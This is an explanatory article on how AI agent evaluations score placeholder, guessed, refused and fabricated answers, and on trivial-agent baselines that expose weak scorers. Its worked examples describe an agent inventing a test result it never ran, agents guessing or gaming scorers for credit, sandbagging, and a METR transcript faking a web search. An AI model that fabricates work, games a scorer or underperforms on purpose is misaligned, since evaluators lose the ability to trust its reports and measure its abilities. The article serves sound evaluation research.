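# Placeholder and give-up answers in AI agent evaluations, and how to tell them from genuine attempts

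## What counts as a placeholder answer, and how agent runs are scored

In tests of AI agents, a placeholder answer is a submission that fills the answer field although nothing the agent did supports it and the agent has no reason to think it correct. An agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps by calling tools such as a command line or a browser. Companies, academic groups and government institutes test agents on set tasks and usually report the share passed. Agents fail many of these tasks, and a failed attempt still tends to produce a stock word, a guess, a refusal or sometimes an account of work that never happened. Researchers have mostly counted these related outputs rather than placeholders themselves, so it is useful to distinguish the terms.

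People use the pass rate as evidence of what an agent can do. An empty submission that earns credit makes the agent look more capable than it is, and a refusal that earns zero can make it look less capable than it is.

### From instruction to score

In an invented example, an evaluator gives an agent a capture-the-flag challenge, a kind of puzzle used in security training. The agent must recover a secret string of the form `flag{...}` from a small program called `vault` on a Linux machine. The program needs a type of processor that the machine lacks, so the agent can read the code but cannot run it. The correct answer is `flag{copper_lantern}`.

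Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide the record of a run, which is one agent's attempt at one task, into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs include the task instruction, the tools and the rules for stopping. Much of this comes from the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its tools and prompts and decides when a run ends. Execution is a loop in which the model writes a message, usually with a tool call in it, and the scaffold carries out the call and returns the result for the model to use in its next message. On `vault`, the agent might first list the readable text in the file and find no flag. It might then use a disassembler, which turns machine code into more readable instructions, and find two blocks of encoded bytes. Next it would write a short script to decode them.

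The outputs are the submission and its score. A scorer, which may be a program, a model or a person, assigns the score. For `vault`, a few lines of code can check whether the submission contains `flag{copper_lantern}`. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes string matching as fast, cheap and objective, but bad at handling valid variations. Anthropic calls a run a "trial" and a scorer a "grader". The transcript is the full record of a run, including its instructions, messages, tool calls and tool outputs, and a string-matching scorer does not check most of it.

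### How a run can end

What an agent leaves in the answer field depends a good deal on how the scaffold lets it end a run. Inspect is a widely used evaluation framework maintained by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the standard Inspect agent runs in a tool loop until the model calls a special submit tool, and by default it gets one attempt. The default prompt describes the model as "attempting to submit the best possible answer" and tells it to call the tool once it has completed the task and has an answer. The prompt doesn't say what the model should do if it has worked on the task but has no answer.

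When the model writes a message without a tool call, the scaffold automatically reminds it to continue, using its best judgement, or to submit if it believes it has finished. The reminder is there because models sometimes announce a submission and then fail to make it. But an agent that has just written that it cannot find the string gets the same reminder, which doesn't offer the option of admitting failure. If evaluators switch off the submit tool, the run ends by default when the model stops calling tools, so the agent's message would end the run as an admission of failure.

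UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a harsher setup. Nine models each attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times. The agent had a Python tool, a command line, two tools for reading compiled programs and a submit tool, and it could submit as many flags as it liked. A run stopped only when the agent submitted the correct flag, overran the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments models read and write). An agent that had concluded it could not solve the task therefore had no way to quit. It could keep working, or it could fill the remaining budget with guesses, apologies and summaries, each of which triggered another automatic message.

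Runs can also end when they reach a limit, which in Inspect can be set on time, messages, model calls, tokens or cost. The scorer then grades whatever output exists at that moment, "nearly always" as incorrect, according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*. Inspect does not score runs that fail with an error, according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, so those runs are not recorded as zeros.

A refusal can be recorded as an error or scored as a wrong answer, depending on how it happens. If the model provider's content filter stops the reply, the evaluator can have Inspect retry the request or use a setting that, according to UK AISI, turns the refusal into an error. The refusal can then appear in the results table as a missing entry. If the model types its refusal into the submit tool, Inspect treats the text like any other answer and the scorer marks it wrong, so a refusal with the same meaning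 can appear as a zero.

Sometimes no model wrote the answer. LangChain's *Max Iterations*, a page of older documentation for a popular agent library, shows an agent reaching its cap of two steps, after which the library returns the fixed sentence "Agent stopped due to max iterations." The alternative setting calls the model one last time and returns its output. In LangChain's demonstration, a prompt had pushed the agent towards a nonexistent tool named Jester, and the forced last call produced "Jester is the tool to use for this question." An evaluator who saw only that line might blame the model for bluffing, when the setting had required an answer from a run that had none. Newer libraries have related features. Hugging Face's *Agents* documents a default cap of 20 steps, a function that writes a final answer from the run's logs, and optional checks that an evaluator can run before accepting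 an answer.

Instructions can also conflict. Kirgis and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the benchmark's prompt called for the agent to abstain while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much context as possible, so the agent could not follow both.

### Six failed runs at one task

Suppose now that six runs at `vault` all fail, each with one submission.

In the first, the agent reads the disassembled code for forty steps, makes no progress and submits `flag{placeholder}`. This is a clear placeholder answer because it fits the required format, but nothing in the run suggests that it could be the secret.

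In the second, the agent lists the readable text in the file, notices a function named `xor_unlock` and submits `flag{x0r_unl0ck}`, since puzzle authors often spell flags that way. An unsupported guess like this could be right by luck or from surface clues, but the agent did not derive it by doing the task. There is no sharp line between such guesses and better-founded ones. *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, includes a run at a word-guessing game in which the agent's search returned no word that fitted all the clues. The agent announced that it would make "strategic guesses" from the letters it knew. METR gives that run as an example of benign behaviour, which seems right because the agent had worked, used what it had learned and announced what it was doing.

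The third run ends almost at once, when the agent types "I'm sorry, but I can't help with extracting secrets" into the submit tool. This is a hard refusal, an explicit statement that the agent will not do the task. One model in UK AISI's study submitted refusals this way, through the tool meant for flags. In a soft refusal, the agent stops engaging with the task without saying that it won't do it. For example, it may ask the user for help, give the user a list of steps to carry out, or sum up its progress and call no more tools.

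In the fourth run, the agent submits `flag{midnight_key}` and reports that it ran `vault` with this string and saw the words "access granted". The program cannot run on that machine, and the transcript contains no such command. This is a fabricated result, an invented value or file that the agent presents as the product of work it did not do. Anthropic's definitions distinguish what an agent reports from the final state of its environment. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. An agent can also fabricate results partway through a run. One METR transcript contains code whose comments describe simulating what a web search might find, where a real implementation would do the search.

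The fifth agent submits the sentence "I could not recover the string; my decoder fails on the second block." This is an abstention, an open statement that the agent does not know the answer or could not complete the task. Giving up means stopping work while time, tokens or untried approaches remain, so an agent that abstains with its last tokens has not given up. An agent can also give up without abstaining, for example by submitting `flag{placeholder}` with most of its budget unused.

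In one run in METR's collection, the agent gave up but was candid about it. It had to train a model to 90% accuracy before making predictions, and it reported that it had not reached the threshold and could not proceed. It had used 50.2% of its tokens, and other models and humans had shown that the task was doable. METR collected 32 unprompted examples of giving up, not counting placeholders. It cautions that, because of how it found the transcripts, such counts are a poor guide to how often the behaviour occurs.

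In the sixth run, the agent writes a script that decodes both blocks of bytes correctly but joins them in the wrong order. The script prints `flag{lantern_copper}`, and the agent submits it.

### Three questions about a failed run

None of the six submissions contains the string `flag{copper_lantern}`, so a pass/fail scorer gives each of them zero. A reviewer can recover much of what that score leaves out by asking whether the agent worked on the task, whether anything in the transcript supports its answer, and whether it said how uncertain it was.

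| Ending | Work on the task | Support in the transcript | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder, `flag{placeholder}` | Yes | None | No |
| Guess, `flag{x0r_unl0ck}` | Barely | A function's name | No |
| Refusal in the submit tool | None | No answer to support | Does not arise |
| Fabricated success, `flag{midnight_key}` | A little | None; the record contradicts the report | No, it claimed proof |
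| Open admission of failure | Yes | No answer to support, but the account of the failure checks out | Yes |
| Wrong result, `flag{lantern_copper}` | Yes | Yes, the decoder's output | No |

Effort alone doesn't distinguish a placeholder from an honest mistake, because an agent can spend a long time with the code before submitting either. Transcript length is also a poor measure of effort, since a scaffold that keeps prompting a refusing model will produce a long transcript with no work in it. Whether the tool calls bear on the problem is a better measure.

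Checking whether the transcript supports the answer separates the sixth run from the others. An evaluator can search backwards for `flag{lantern_copper}` and find the script that printed it, but the same search for `flag{midnight_key}` finds nothing before the submission. A sound inference can still look like a guess under this check if the agent reached it in reasoning that the transcript does not preserve.

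Candour is independent of both. The sixth agent did real work and got a supported answer, but did not mention that it had no way to test the string. A note of doubt would have improved its submission. The first agent could have written that `flag{placeholder}` was only there to satisfy the form, which would have made its submission both a placeholder and an abstention.

### Where gaming begins

Gaming means submitting something to earn credit that the agent's work does not support. This definition depends on the agent's purpose, which none of the three questions establishes, so an odd-looking answer alone is not enough evidence to call a submission gaming.

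A placeholder often fails to meet it. Under string matching, `flag{placeholder}` has no realistic chance of scoring. The submit tool accepts only text, the default prompt asks for the best possible answer, and the agent gets reminders to finish, so it may type a dummy word because it has to submit something. The interpretation would change if the scorer gave partial credit for any well-formed flag and the agent's reasoning mentioned that credit before it submitted. The string would be identical in both cases, so Kirgis and colleagues insist that classifying such behaviour requires the full set of instructions and constraints as well as the agent's actions.

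The guess is harder to classify. If the scoring rule doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing is a sensible response to a prompt that asks for the best possible answer. An evaluator who never ruled out guesses has weak grounds for calling one an exploit. The fabricated report is the most likely of the six to be gaming, since its false test result has no honest use. It would earn no credit from string matching, but a person or model grading the agent's final message might accept it.

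A wrong answer after real work is a genuine attempt, not gaming. The sixth agent claimed credit only for what its analysis had produced, but the analysis contained an error. Its zero is a fair measurement of that attempt, at least, because the agent tried to decode the program and got it wrong. The third agent never tried, so its zero doesn't show how well an attempt would have gone. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* notes more generally that pass rates show how often agents fail but not why, and that failures through refusal may not indicate a limit of capability.

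An agent is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, if it could have recovered the string but chose to fail. Any of the six endings could result from sandbagging, but none is evidence of it on its own, and METR warns that models may give up early for entirely benign reasons.

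## What a guess is worth under different scoring rules

A pass/fail scorer gives one point for a right answer and zero for everything else. If an agent's best guess has probability p of being right, submitting it earns p points on average. Admitting failure earns zero, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. In the `vault` example, the agent that guessed `flag{x0r_unl0ck}` from a function's name lost no points by guessing. The agent that explained where its decoder had failed gave up whatever small chance it had of guessing right.

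Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this argument to explain why language models state falsehoods confidently. They compare the models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank earns nothing. Developers choose and tune models partly by their scores on tests marked this way, so models keep bluffing even after training that should stop it.

### Why abstaining never wins under pass/fail scoring

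Kalai and colleagues call a grader binary if it gives every response either 0 or 1 and gives 0 to every abstention. The test-taker knows that the grader is binary and which replies count as abstentions, but it doesn't know which answer is right. Its beliefs on that point form a probability distribution ρ over the possible graders g. With R as the set of plausible responses and A as the abstentions among them, their Observation 1 is:

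$$A \cap \underset{r \in R}{\mathrm{arg\,max}}\; \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \rho}[g(r)] = \emptyset$$

In words, whatever the test-taker believes, no abstention is among the responses with the highest expected score.

The proof in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026; *Nature* version) assumes that the set of possible answers is finite and that every possible grader accepts at least one of them. The answers' chances of being accepted then add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a chance above zero, while an abstention has none. With N possible answers, the best one has a chance of at least 1/N, which is a quarter on a four-option question and close to zero on a long password.

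Observation 1 applies to the best available guess, not to every string that fills the field. A dummy answer such as `flag{placeholder}` scores zero, the same as an honest admission of failure. The observation is also only about scores, so it doesn't show that a model that guesses has worked out its odds.

A model that can search the web will be sure of more answers, but as Kalai and colleagues point out, binary grading still rewards guessing whenever the search doesn't turn up an answer the model is confident in. The same is true of other tools, such as a disassembler.

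"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten benchmarks that feature in popular leaderboards to see how many give no credit for "I don't know". Nine give none and grade answers as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10, but an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair reply that contains invented facts. The survey is small and consists mostly of question answering, though it includes SWE-bench, which asks a model to repair real software and runs unit tests on its patch. Four of the ten use language models as graders, which may sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as right.

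The scoring rule can decide which of two models looks better. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer, yet o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the questions, GPT-5-mini did better.

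### How much guessing can add

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and solves 40. On the other 60, it picks at random among four options. On average, 15 of those guesses will be right, so the agent scores about 55, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. An agent that solved 45 tasks and abstained on the rest would usually score lower.

An agent that solves a share s of the tasks and guesses the rest with success rate g scores s + (1 − s)g. Guessing raises weak agents' scores more than strong agents' scores, which shrinks the gaps between them. An agent that solves nothing scores 25 on this test, so it trails the agent that solves 40 by 30 points instead of 40.

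Repeated attempts make this much worse. Evaluators sometimes count a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. Ten independent guesses among four options all miss with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%, so the agent gets credit for roughly 57 of the 60 tasks it can't do and scores about 96.6. The agent that solves nothing scores about 94.4. The two agents differ by 40 solved tasks but only about two points, which is well within the noise. If the agent learns when a guess is wrong and can try again, four guesses per task are enough for a perfect score.

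Guessing doesn't help if the answer is a long random string. A flag made of 16 random hexadecimal characters has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, so ten guesses on each of 60 tasks would not measurably raise the score. The flag for `vault` falls between these extremes. If its author drew two words from a list of 2,000, there are four million combinations, and an agent that had seen a telling function name might need to consider far fewer. Evaluators therefore have to consider what the agent can see, as well as the answer's length, when judging how easy it is to guess. Yes/no answers and small whole numbers are easy to guess, as are some answers in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research.

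A placeholder with no chance of being right can't inflate a score if the scorer works as intended. An agent that solves 40 of 100 tasks and writes `flag{placeholder}` on the other 60 scores 40, the same as if it had left them blank. But the placeholder can obscure why those runs failed, because it looks the same whether the task was too hard, a tool broke or the agent stopped early.

### Correcting for guesses after the fact

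Examiners long ago worked out a way to remove the benefit of guessing from multiple-choice scores. With k options per question, they subtract a fraction of the wrong answers from the right ones:

$$\text{corrected score} = \text{right} - \frac{\text{wrong}}{k-1}$$

The derivation assumes that a test-taker knows some answers and guesses at random on G other questions, each with k options. On average, G/k of the guesses are right and G(k − 1)/k are wrong. Dividing the number of wrong answers by k − 1 therefore gives the average number of lucky guesses, G/k, and subtracting this from the number of right answers leaves the number the test-taker knew. In the example, which has four options per question, 55 right answers and 45 wrong ones give 55 − 45/3 = 40.

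The formula corrects for guessing on average, but not exactly in every run. If the agent gets lucky on 18 of its 60 guesses, it has 58 right and 42 wrong, and its corrected score is 44, although it got only 40 right without guessing.

It also assumes that every wrong answer was a random guess among all k options. Suppose the agent can rule out two options on each unsolved question. It then guesses right half the time and ends with 70 right and 30 wrong, and the formula gives 60. Some of that may be fair credit for partial knowledge, but the agent solved only 40 tasks. The formula can also give a score that is too low. If an agent works through all 60 hard tasks and reaches a plausible wrong answer each time, it has 40 right and 60 wrong, and the formula deducts 20 points for lucky guesses it never made, leaving a corrected score of 20.

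That second failure matters more for agents, which often give wrong answers after real work, as in the sixth run at `vault`. A free-text answer such as a flag has no natural k. As the number of possible answers grows, the correction shrinks towards zero, as it should, because guessing gains almost nothing.

### Charging for wrong answers

The correction for guessing makes a blind guess worth zero on average. An evaluator can go further and make even a fairly promising guess unattractive. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong one lose L points and an abstention earn 0. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth p − (1 − p)L on average. That is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the evaluator sets that fraction equal to t and solves for the penalty:

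$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% need penalties of 1, 3 and 9. Kalai and colleagues give the formula, t/(1 − t), in their 2025 preprint but mistakenly print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds, and the *Nature* version uses 3. The old correction for guessing is a special case. On a question with k options, its penalty of 1/(k − 1) sets the threshold at 1/k, the success rate of a blind guess.

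A scoring rule can also reward abstentions instead of penalizing wrong answers. In the *Nature* version, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. These scores are a rescaling of those under the penalty rule, so the best decision on each question stays the same. Kalai and colleagues preferred this form because test-takers can see the threshold directly. If abstaining earns 75% credit, they should answer only if they have a better than 75% chance of being right.

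The table shows what happens to the agent that solves 40 of 100 tasks, depending on what it submits for the other 60.

| Submission on the 60 unsolved tasks | One point per right answer | Right if any of ten tries hits | Right minus wrong/3 | Penalty of 3 per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Random guess among four options | 55 | 97 | 40 | −80 |
| Answer that cannot be right | 40 | 40 | 20 | −140 |

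The bottom row covers both placeholders and honest mistakes. No rule in the table can separate them, because each score depends only on whether the submission was right, wrong or an abstention. Under a penalty, a dummy string that an agent typed to fill in the form loses as many points as a confident wrong answer.

Some large exams for people, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties like these. Kalai and colleagues stress that such exams state the rule in their instructions, and they propose writing the threshold into each question for models too. They want existing benchmarks such as SWE-bench to do this, because a separate honesty test is easy to ignore. If the penalty were unstated, a model would lose points for misjudging a risk it had no information about.

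### Whether models follow a stated rule

Stating a scoring rule helps only if models act on it. Several studies tested whether they do in 2026, all with questions that a model answers in one reply. These studies count wrong answers and abstentions, but not placeholders.

Kalai and colleagues tested the most capable models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions under stated thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. All four abstained more as the threshold rose. Stating the rule also improved their results. Under a penalty of 1, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question when the prompt didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. Grok 4's average rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

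But the models still answered many questions on which they had less than the required chance of being right. Under penalties of 3 and 9, all four averaged below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

In the same experiment, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told never to abstain, while the other three models' accuracy barely changed. Claude had probably been declining questions that it could sometimes get right. Comparing the four models on plain accuracy would therefore have measured their willingness to guess as well as their knowledge.

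More abstention doesn't prove that a model is following the threshold, though. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short trivia questions to separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of offering abstention as a reply. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

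Without the extra line, abstention had plenty of room to rise with the threshold, but it fell by 5.5 points. With the line, the 91% rate left little room for an increase, but four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points. Even with no scoring rule, adding the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%. So the small models were mostly responding to the named option. They also missed questions they could have answered correctly, since they were right on 35% to 61% of questions when Moon forced them to answer.

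One possible explanation is that the models did not know how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, gave the rule and asked whether to submit or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 models averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.182 when the prompt described the choice without an actual question. Two models with 14 billion parameters responded much more to the stated probabilities, but they still hardly changed how often they abstained on their own answers.

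Agents sometimes face tasks that nobody could solve with the tools provided. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) comes closer to that situation. Kim and Jung deleted the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions and had nine models either choose one of the remaining options or write "ABSTAIN". The prompt included the scoring rule (4 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining) and an instruction to abstain if no listed option was valid. The models still picked an invalid option in between 9.9% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) and 52.2% (GPT-4.1-nano) of replies.

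Not knowing the mathematics doesn't fully explain this. On questions it had answered correctly in every run before the deletion, Gemini 3.0 Flash still chose a wrong option 9.1% of the time. That figure rose to 31.2% when the prompt gave the scoring rule without the advice about missing answers. Kim and Jung varied the penalty between 0.5, 1 and 2 points on six models, and it made little difference for any of them.

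That last result is weaker evidence against penalties than it looks. With 4 points for a right answer, those penalties set confidence thresholds of only 11%, 20% and 33%. At all three, a model should abstain if it saw that every option was wrong and answer if it was sure of its wrong choice. The test shows that models often fail to notice that there is no right answer, or choose an option anyway, but it shows less about how they weigh risk.

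Training might teach a model to apply a threshold, but results so far are mixed. Moon trained one small model on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 30%, a threshold not used in training, the model should have answered more questions than at 50%, but it answered fewer (17% against 31%). The learned caution was also fragile. At a threshold of 75%, the model answered 1% of questions, but more than 90% after Moon added a line asking for a reply of a few words.

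Another approach is to let a separate selector decide whether to release a model's answer. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a selector to estimate whether answers from Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter open model, were correct. The system released an answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold. With a simpler filter based on the original model's own confidence, the system answered 20.2% of 2,000 trivia questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. With the selector, it answered 30.9%, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. The researchers also changed the answering model's reinforcement learning, but this brought no consistent gain.

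The selector did worse on unfamiliar material. On a second set of 500 questions, it beat the simpler filter but scored below a system that always abstained. Moon found something similar with a filter tuned on one trivia set and applied to another. An evaluator using such a filter would need labelled examples from the same kind of task, which are expensive when each one is a long agent run.

### From questions to agent runs

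The arithmetic applies to agents unchanged, since it depends only on the scoring rule and the chance of being right, but the behavioural findings apply less well. A model answering trivia from memory can rely on little besides its own confidence, whereas an agent can often run its code, check a flag against the program or look for a second source. A stated penalty might therefore lead an agent to test its answer before submitting it, an effect that none of these studies could detect. Moon's results also come mostly from models much smaller than those companies use as agents, and the four frontier models in the *Nature* study did respond to the threshold, though not strongly enough.

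The effect of telling a model what to reply if it wants to abstain seems the most relevant to placeholders. The default Inspect prompt does not include such an instruction. If agents react as Moon's small models did, adding a one-sentence instruction could replace many dummy strings with honest reports of failure, but it could also lead agents to abandon tasks they would have solved. Measuring the size of each effect requires experiments that give agents this option.

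Adding a penalty for wrong answers makes matters worse if the agent can't end its run without submitting an answer. The agent would lose 3 points for `flag{placeholder}` even though it had no way to stop with a smaller loss. The scaffold's design would lower its score, and the penalty would not discourage more placeholders.

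## Scorers tested with submissions that contain no work

Even a placeholder can raise a score if the scorer is faulty. Evaluators can check for this by giving the real scorer a submission that contains no work, such as an empty file, the same constant for every question or a set of invented records. The resulting score is the test's trivial baseline. It should be zero, or close to the score for blind guessing if the answers are easy to guess.

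Testing a scorer with an empty submission takes very little compute because no model has to run. A scorer that rejects everything would also pass this test, so evaluators need to submit a known correct solution as well. These tests check only the scorer and don't measure how many placeholders real agents submit.

### An agent that does nothing

τ-bench tests agents on customer service. The agent talks to a user, follows a written policy and changes records in a company's database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried an agent that returned immediately without doing anything. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

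The do-nothing agent's passes come from requests that an agent should refuse. Suppose a user asks to cancel a non-refundable flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, check the policy and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. τ-bench's scorer compares the final database with the correct one and, on some tasks, also checks the agent's replies for required text. This task requires no text, so an agent that never looks up the booking also passes, because it too leaves the database unchanged.

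These tasks can still detect an agent that changes records it should have left alone. The GPT-4o agent must have failed some of them this way, because it would have scored at least 38% if it had passed them all. But an agent that breaks down at the first step gets the same credit as one that applies the policy correctly.

Repeated runs can make a do-nothing agent look even better. Evaluators sometimes measure reliability by counting only the tasks an agent passes on every attempt. An agent with an independent 60% chance of passing each attempt would pass four out of four on only 13% of tasks. The do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time, so it still scores 38%.

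Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that output the whole database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. The extra passes came from tasks that require the agent to leave the database unchanged and include a short text, such as "4", in its reply. The scorer accepts that text anywhere in the reply, so an agent that outputs everything will include it.

One possible fix is to require evidence of a refusal, such as a lookup of the booking or a message declining the request. But an agent could meet the first requirement by looking up the booking and then stopping, and requiring a set phrase would fail agents that refuse in other words. Evaluators could instead report the impossible tasks separately, so that credit for doing nothing doesn't count toward the score on the other tasks. They can also run the do-nothing agent on whichever version of τ-bench they use to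 see what score it still gets.

Zhu and colleagues drew on 17 widely used agent benchmarks to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, then applied it to ten of them. The checklist requires correct end states that trivial changes can't produce, and scorers that an agent can't beat by listing every possible answer. It also requires developers to publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Nine of the ten benchmarks had no such score, including WebArena, whose model judge accepted empty replies on tasks labelled "N/A". The exception was GAIA, a test of general assistants, which was credited for reporting a search engine's score.

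A good checklist score doesn't replace the do-nothing result. Zhu and colleagues use that result as an example of poor task validity, because an agent can pass without the ability the task is supposed to measure. Yet on the checklist's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, they give τ-bench 100 out of 100 for task validity and mark it down under outcome validity instead, where it gets 50.

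### Invented records with a tidy log

τ-bench at least compares the agent's result with a correct one. The original scorer for ComtradeBench didn't. In this benchmark, an agent collects records from a simulated trade-data service that delivers them in pages, sometimes fails and mixes in duplicates and summary rows. The agent has to fetch every page, clean the records and submit them with a description of the data (the metadata) and a log of the run.

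*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) audits a fixed scoring script that awards up to 100 points. The script awards 30 of these for "correctness" by comparing the number of submitted lines with the number in the agent's own metadata, and never checks the records against the true ones. It also awards points for logging a retry rather than for recovering the data.

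Zhang and colleagues ran three ready-made submissions through the script and reported the results on a scale from 0 to 1. An empty data file with well-formed metadata and a tidy log scored 0.648. The correct records and a set of records with invented identifiers both scored 0.987. In another test, contradictory metadata lowered the score of the correct records by 0.398. If that submission started from 0.987, it ended at 0.589, below the empty file.

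The researchers could score submissions properly because a program had generated the data, so they could regenerate the true records exactly. They used F1, which combines precision (the share of submitted records that are right) with recall (the share of true records that the agent submitted):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If an agent submits 80 records and 60 of them are among the 100 true ones, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is about 0.67. The invented set has an F1 of 0, and the correct set has an F1 of 1.

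The original scorer had also affected a research finding. Its scores confirmed the prediction Zhang and colleagues had made for a preregistered stress test, but the effect disappeared when they rescored the same runs against the true records.

Replacing the scorer wasn't enough to tell the models apart. The original scaffold retried failed requests, fetched the remaining pages, removed duplicates and submitted the result, so the model had almost nothing to decide. A script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, while Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5. In an experiment with seven models, all seven submitted identical data under this scaffold, so they tied under either scorer. Differences appeared only when the researchers gave those jobs to the model and also scored its records against the true set. Across eight models, F1 then ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for Llama-3.3-70B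 and Qwen2.5-7B.

Sending a ready-made submission straight to the scorer skips the scaffold, so this test can't detect work that the scaffold does for the agent. To detect that, an evaluator has to run the whole system with a simple script in place of the model. The ComtradeBench audit also doesn't show how common such scorers are, because Zhang and colleagues were examining their own benchmark after it had given very different models similar scores.

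### A report without results

Some benchmarks give credit for how an agent worked as well as for what it produced. A convincing report could then earn points even if the agent produced nothing else. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) scores process and outcome separately. In its 16 tasks, which come from published biological studies, agents analyse microscope images, for example by outlining cells or tracking them over time. The outcome score compares the required files with the study's results. A missing file gets zero, and reports, code and figures don't count. For the process score, a model that can read images judges the reports, code and figures against an expert's criteria.

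By design, an empty submission gets an outcome score of zero, and so does one that contains only a report of an analysis the agent never ran. The report could still earn process credit if the judging model accepted it as true. Pan and colleagues found that process scores couldn't distinguish correct runs from wrong ones, and they rank agents by outcome alone. If they added the two scores, an agent could partly make up for missing work by describing it well.

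An evaluator should also test such a scorer with correctly formatted files whose contents are meaningless. BIABench scores image outlines by Dice, a measure of overlap that divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas. If cells covered a quarter of a hypothetical image, a file that marked every pixel as cell would score 2 × 0.25/(1 + 0.25) = 0.4. An evaluator who tested only missing files would record a baseline of zero and might mistake that 0.4 for partial success.

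### Subtracting the trivial baseline

Evaluators can correct for a baseline like this by building it into the score, as *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) does. In its benchmark, BOTTLED, an agent has to label millions of items on a budget too small to run a language model on each one, so it needs another method, such as training a small model or writing a program. The scorer fills in any predictions missing at the end of the run with fallback answers that contain no information about the items.

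The trivial baseline b is the score of a file made up entirely of fallback answers. The ceiling a is the score of the correct labels. An agent with a score of s then has a normalised score of:

$$r = \frac{s - b}{a - b}$$

Fallback answers therefore score 0 and perfect answers score 1. On a four-option test with a 25% baseline, the formula converts a raw score of 55% to 40%, the same result as the old correction for guessing.

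One BOTTLED task, RAID, is to rate how likely it is that a language model wrote a given document. Its metric, AUROC, is the chance that a random machine-written document gets a higher rating than a random human-written one, with ties counting as half. The fallback rating is 0.5 for every document, so every comparison is a tie and the baseline AUROC is 0.5. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.713, which rescales to (0.713 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.426.

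The table applies the formula to two models on all three tasks, using a ceiling of 1 for each task. The baseline for rating search results follows from the averages that Sonthalia and colleagues published.

| Task | Fallback score | Claude Opus 5, raw | Claude Opus 5, normalised | GPT-5.6 Sol, raw | GPT-5.6 Sol, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting product details (MAVE) | 0 | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
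| Rating search results (ESCI) | About 0.198 | 0.499 | 0.375 | 0.198 | 0 |
| Detecting machine-written text (RAID) | 0.5 | 0.713 | 0.426 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.421 | | 0.061 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's raw scores of 0.198 and 0.500 are what the fallback answers earn, though they could be mistaken for weak results. Four of its six runs used up their budget without delivering the output file, which would explain both scores.

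The formula removes only the credit that the chosen fallback earns. For MAVE, the fallback is an empty string, which scores zero. But on 1.78 million of the 4.77 million items, the listing doesn't give the requested detail and the right answer is a "no value" token. An agent that always returned this token would be right on 37% of items without reading any of them. Depending on how the metric treats those answers, the agent's normalised score could be well above zero. Evaluators should therefore try several constant answers and use the best-scoring one as the baseline.

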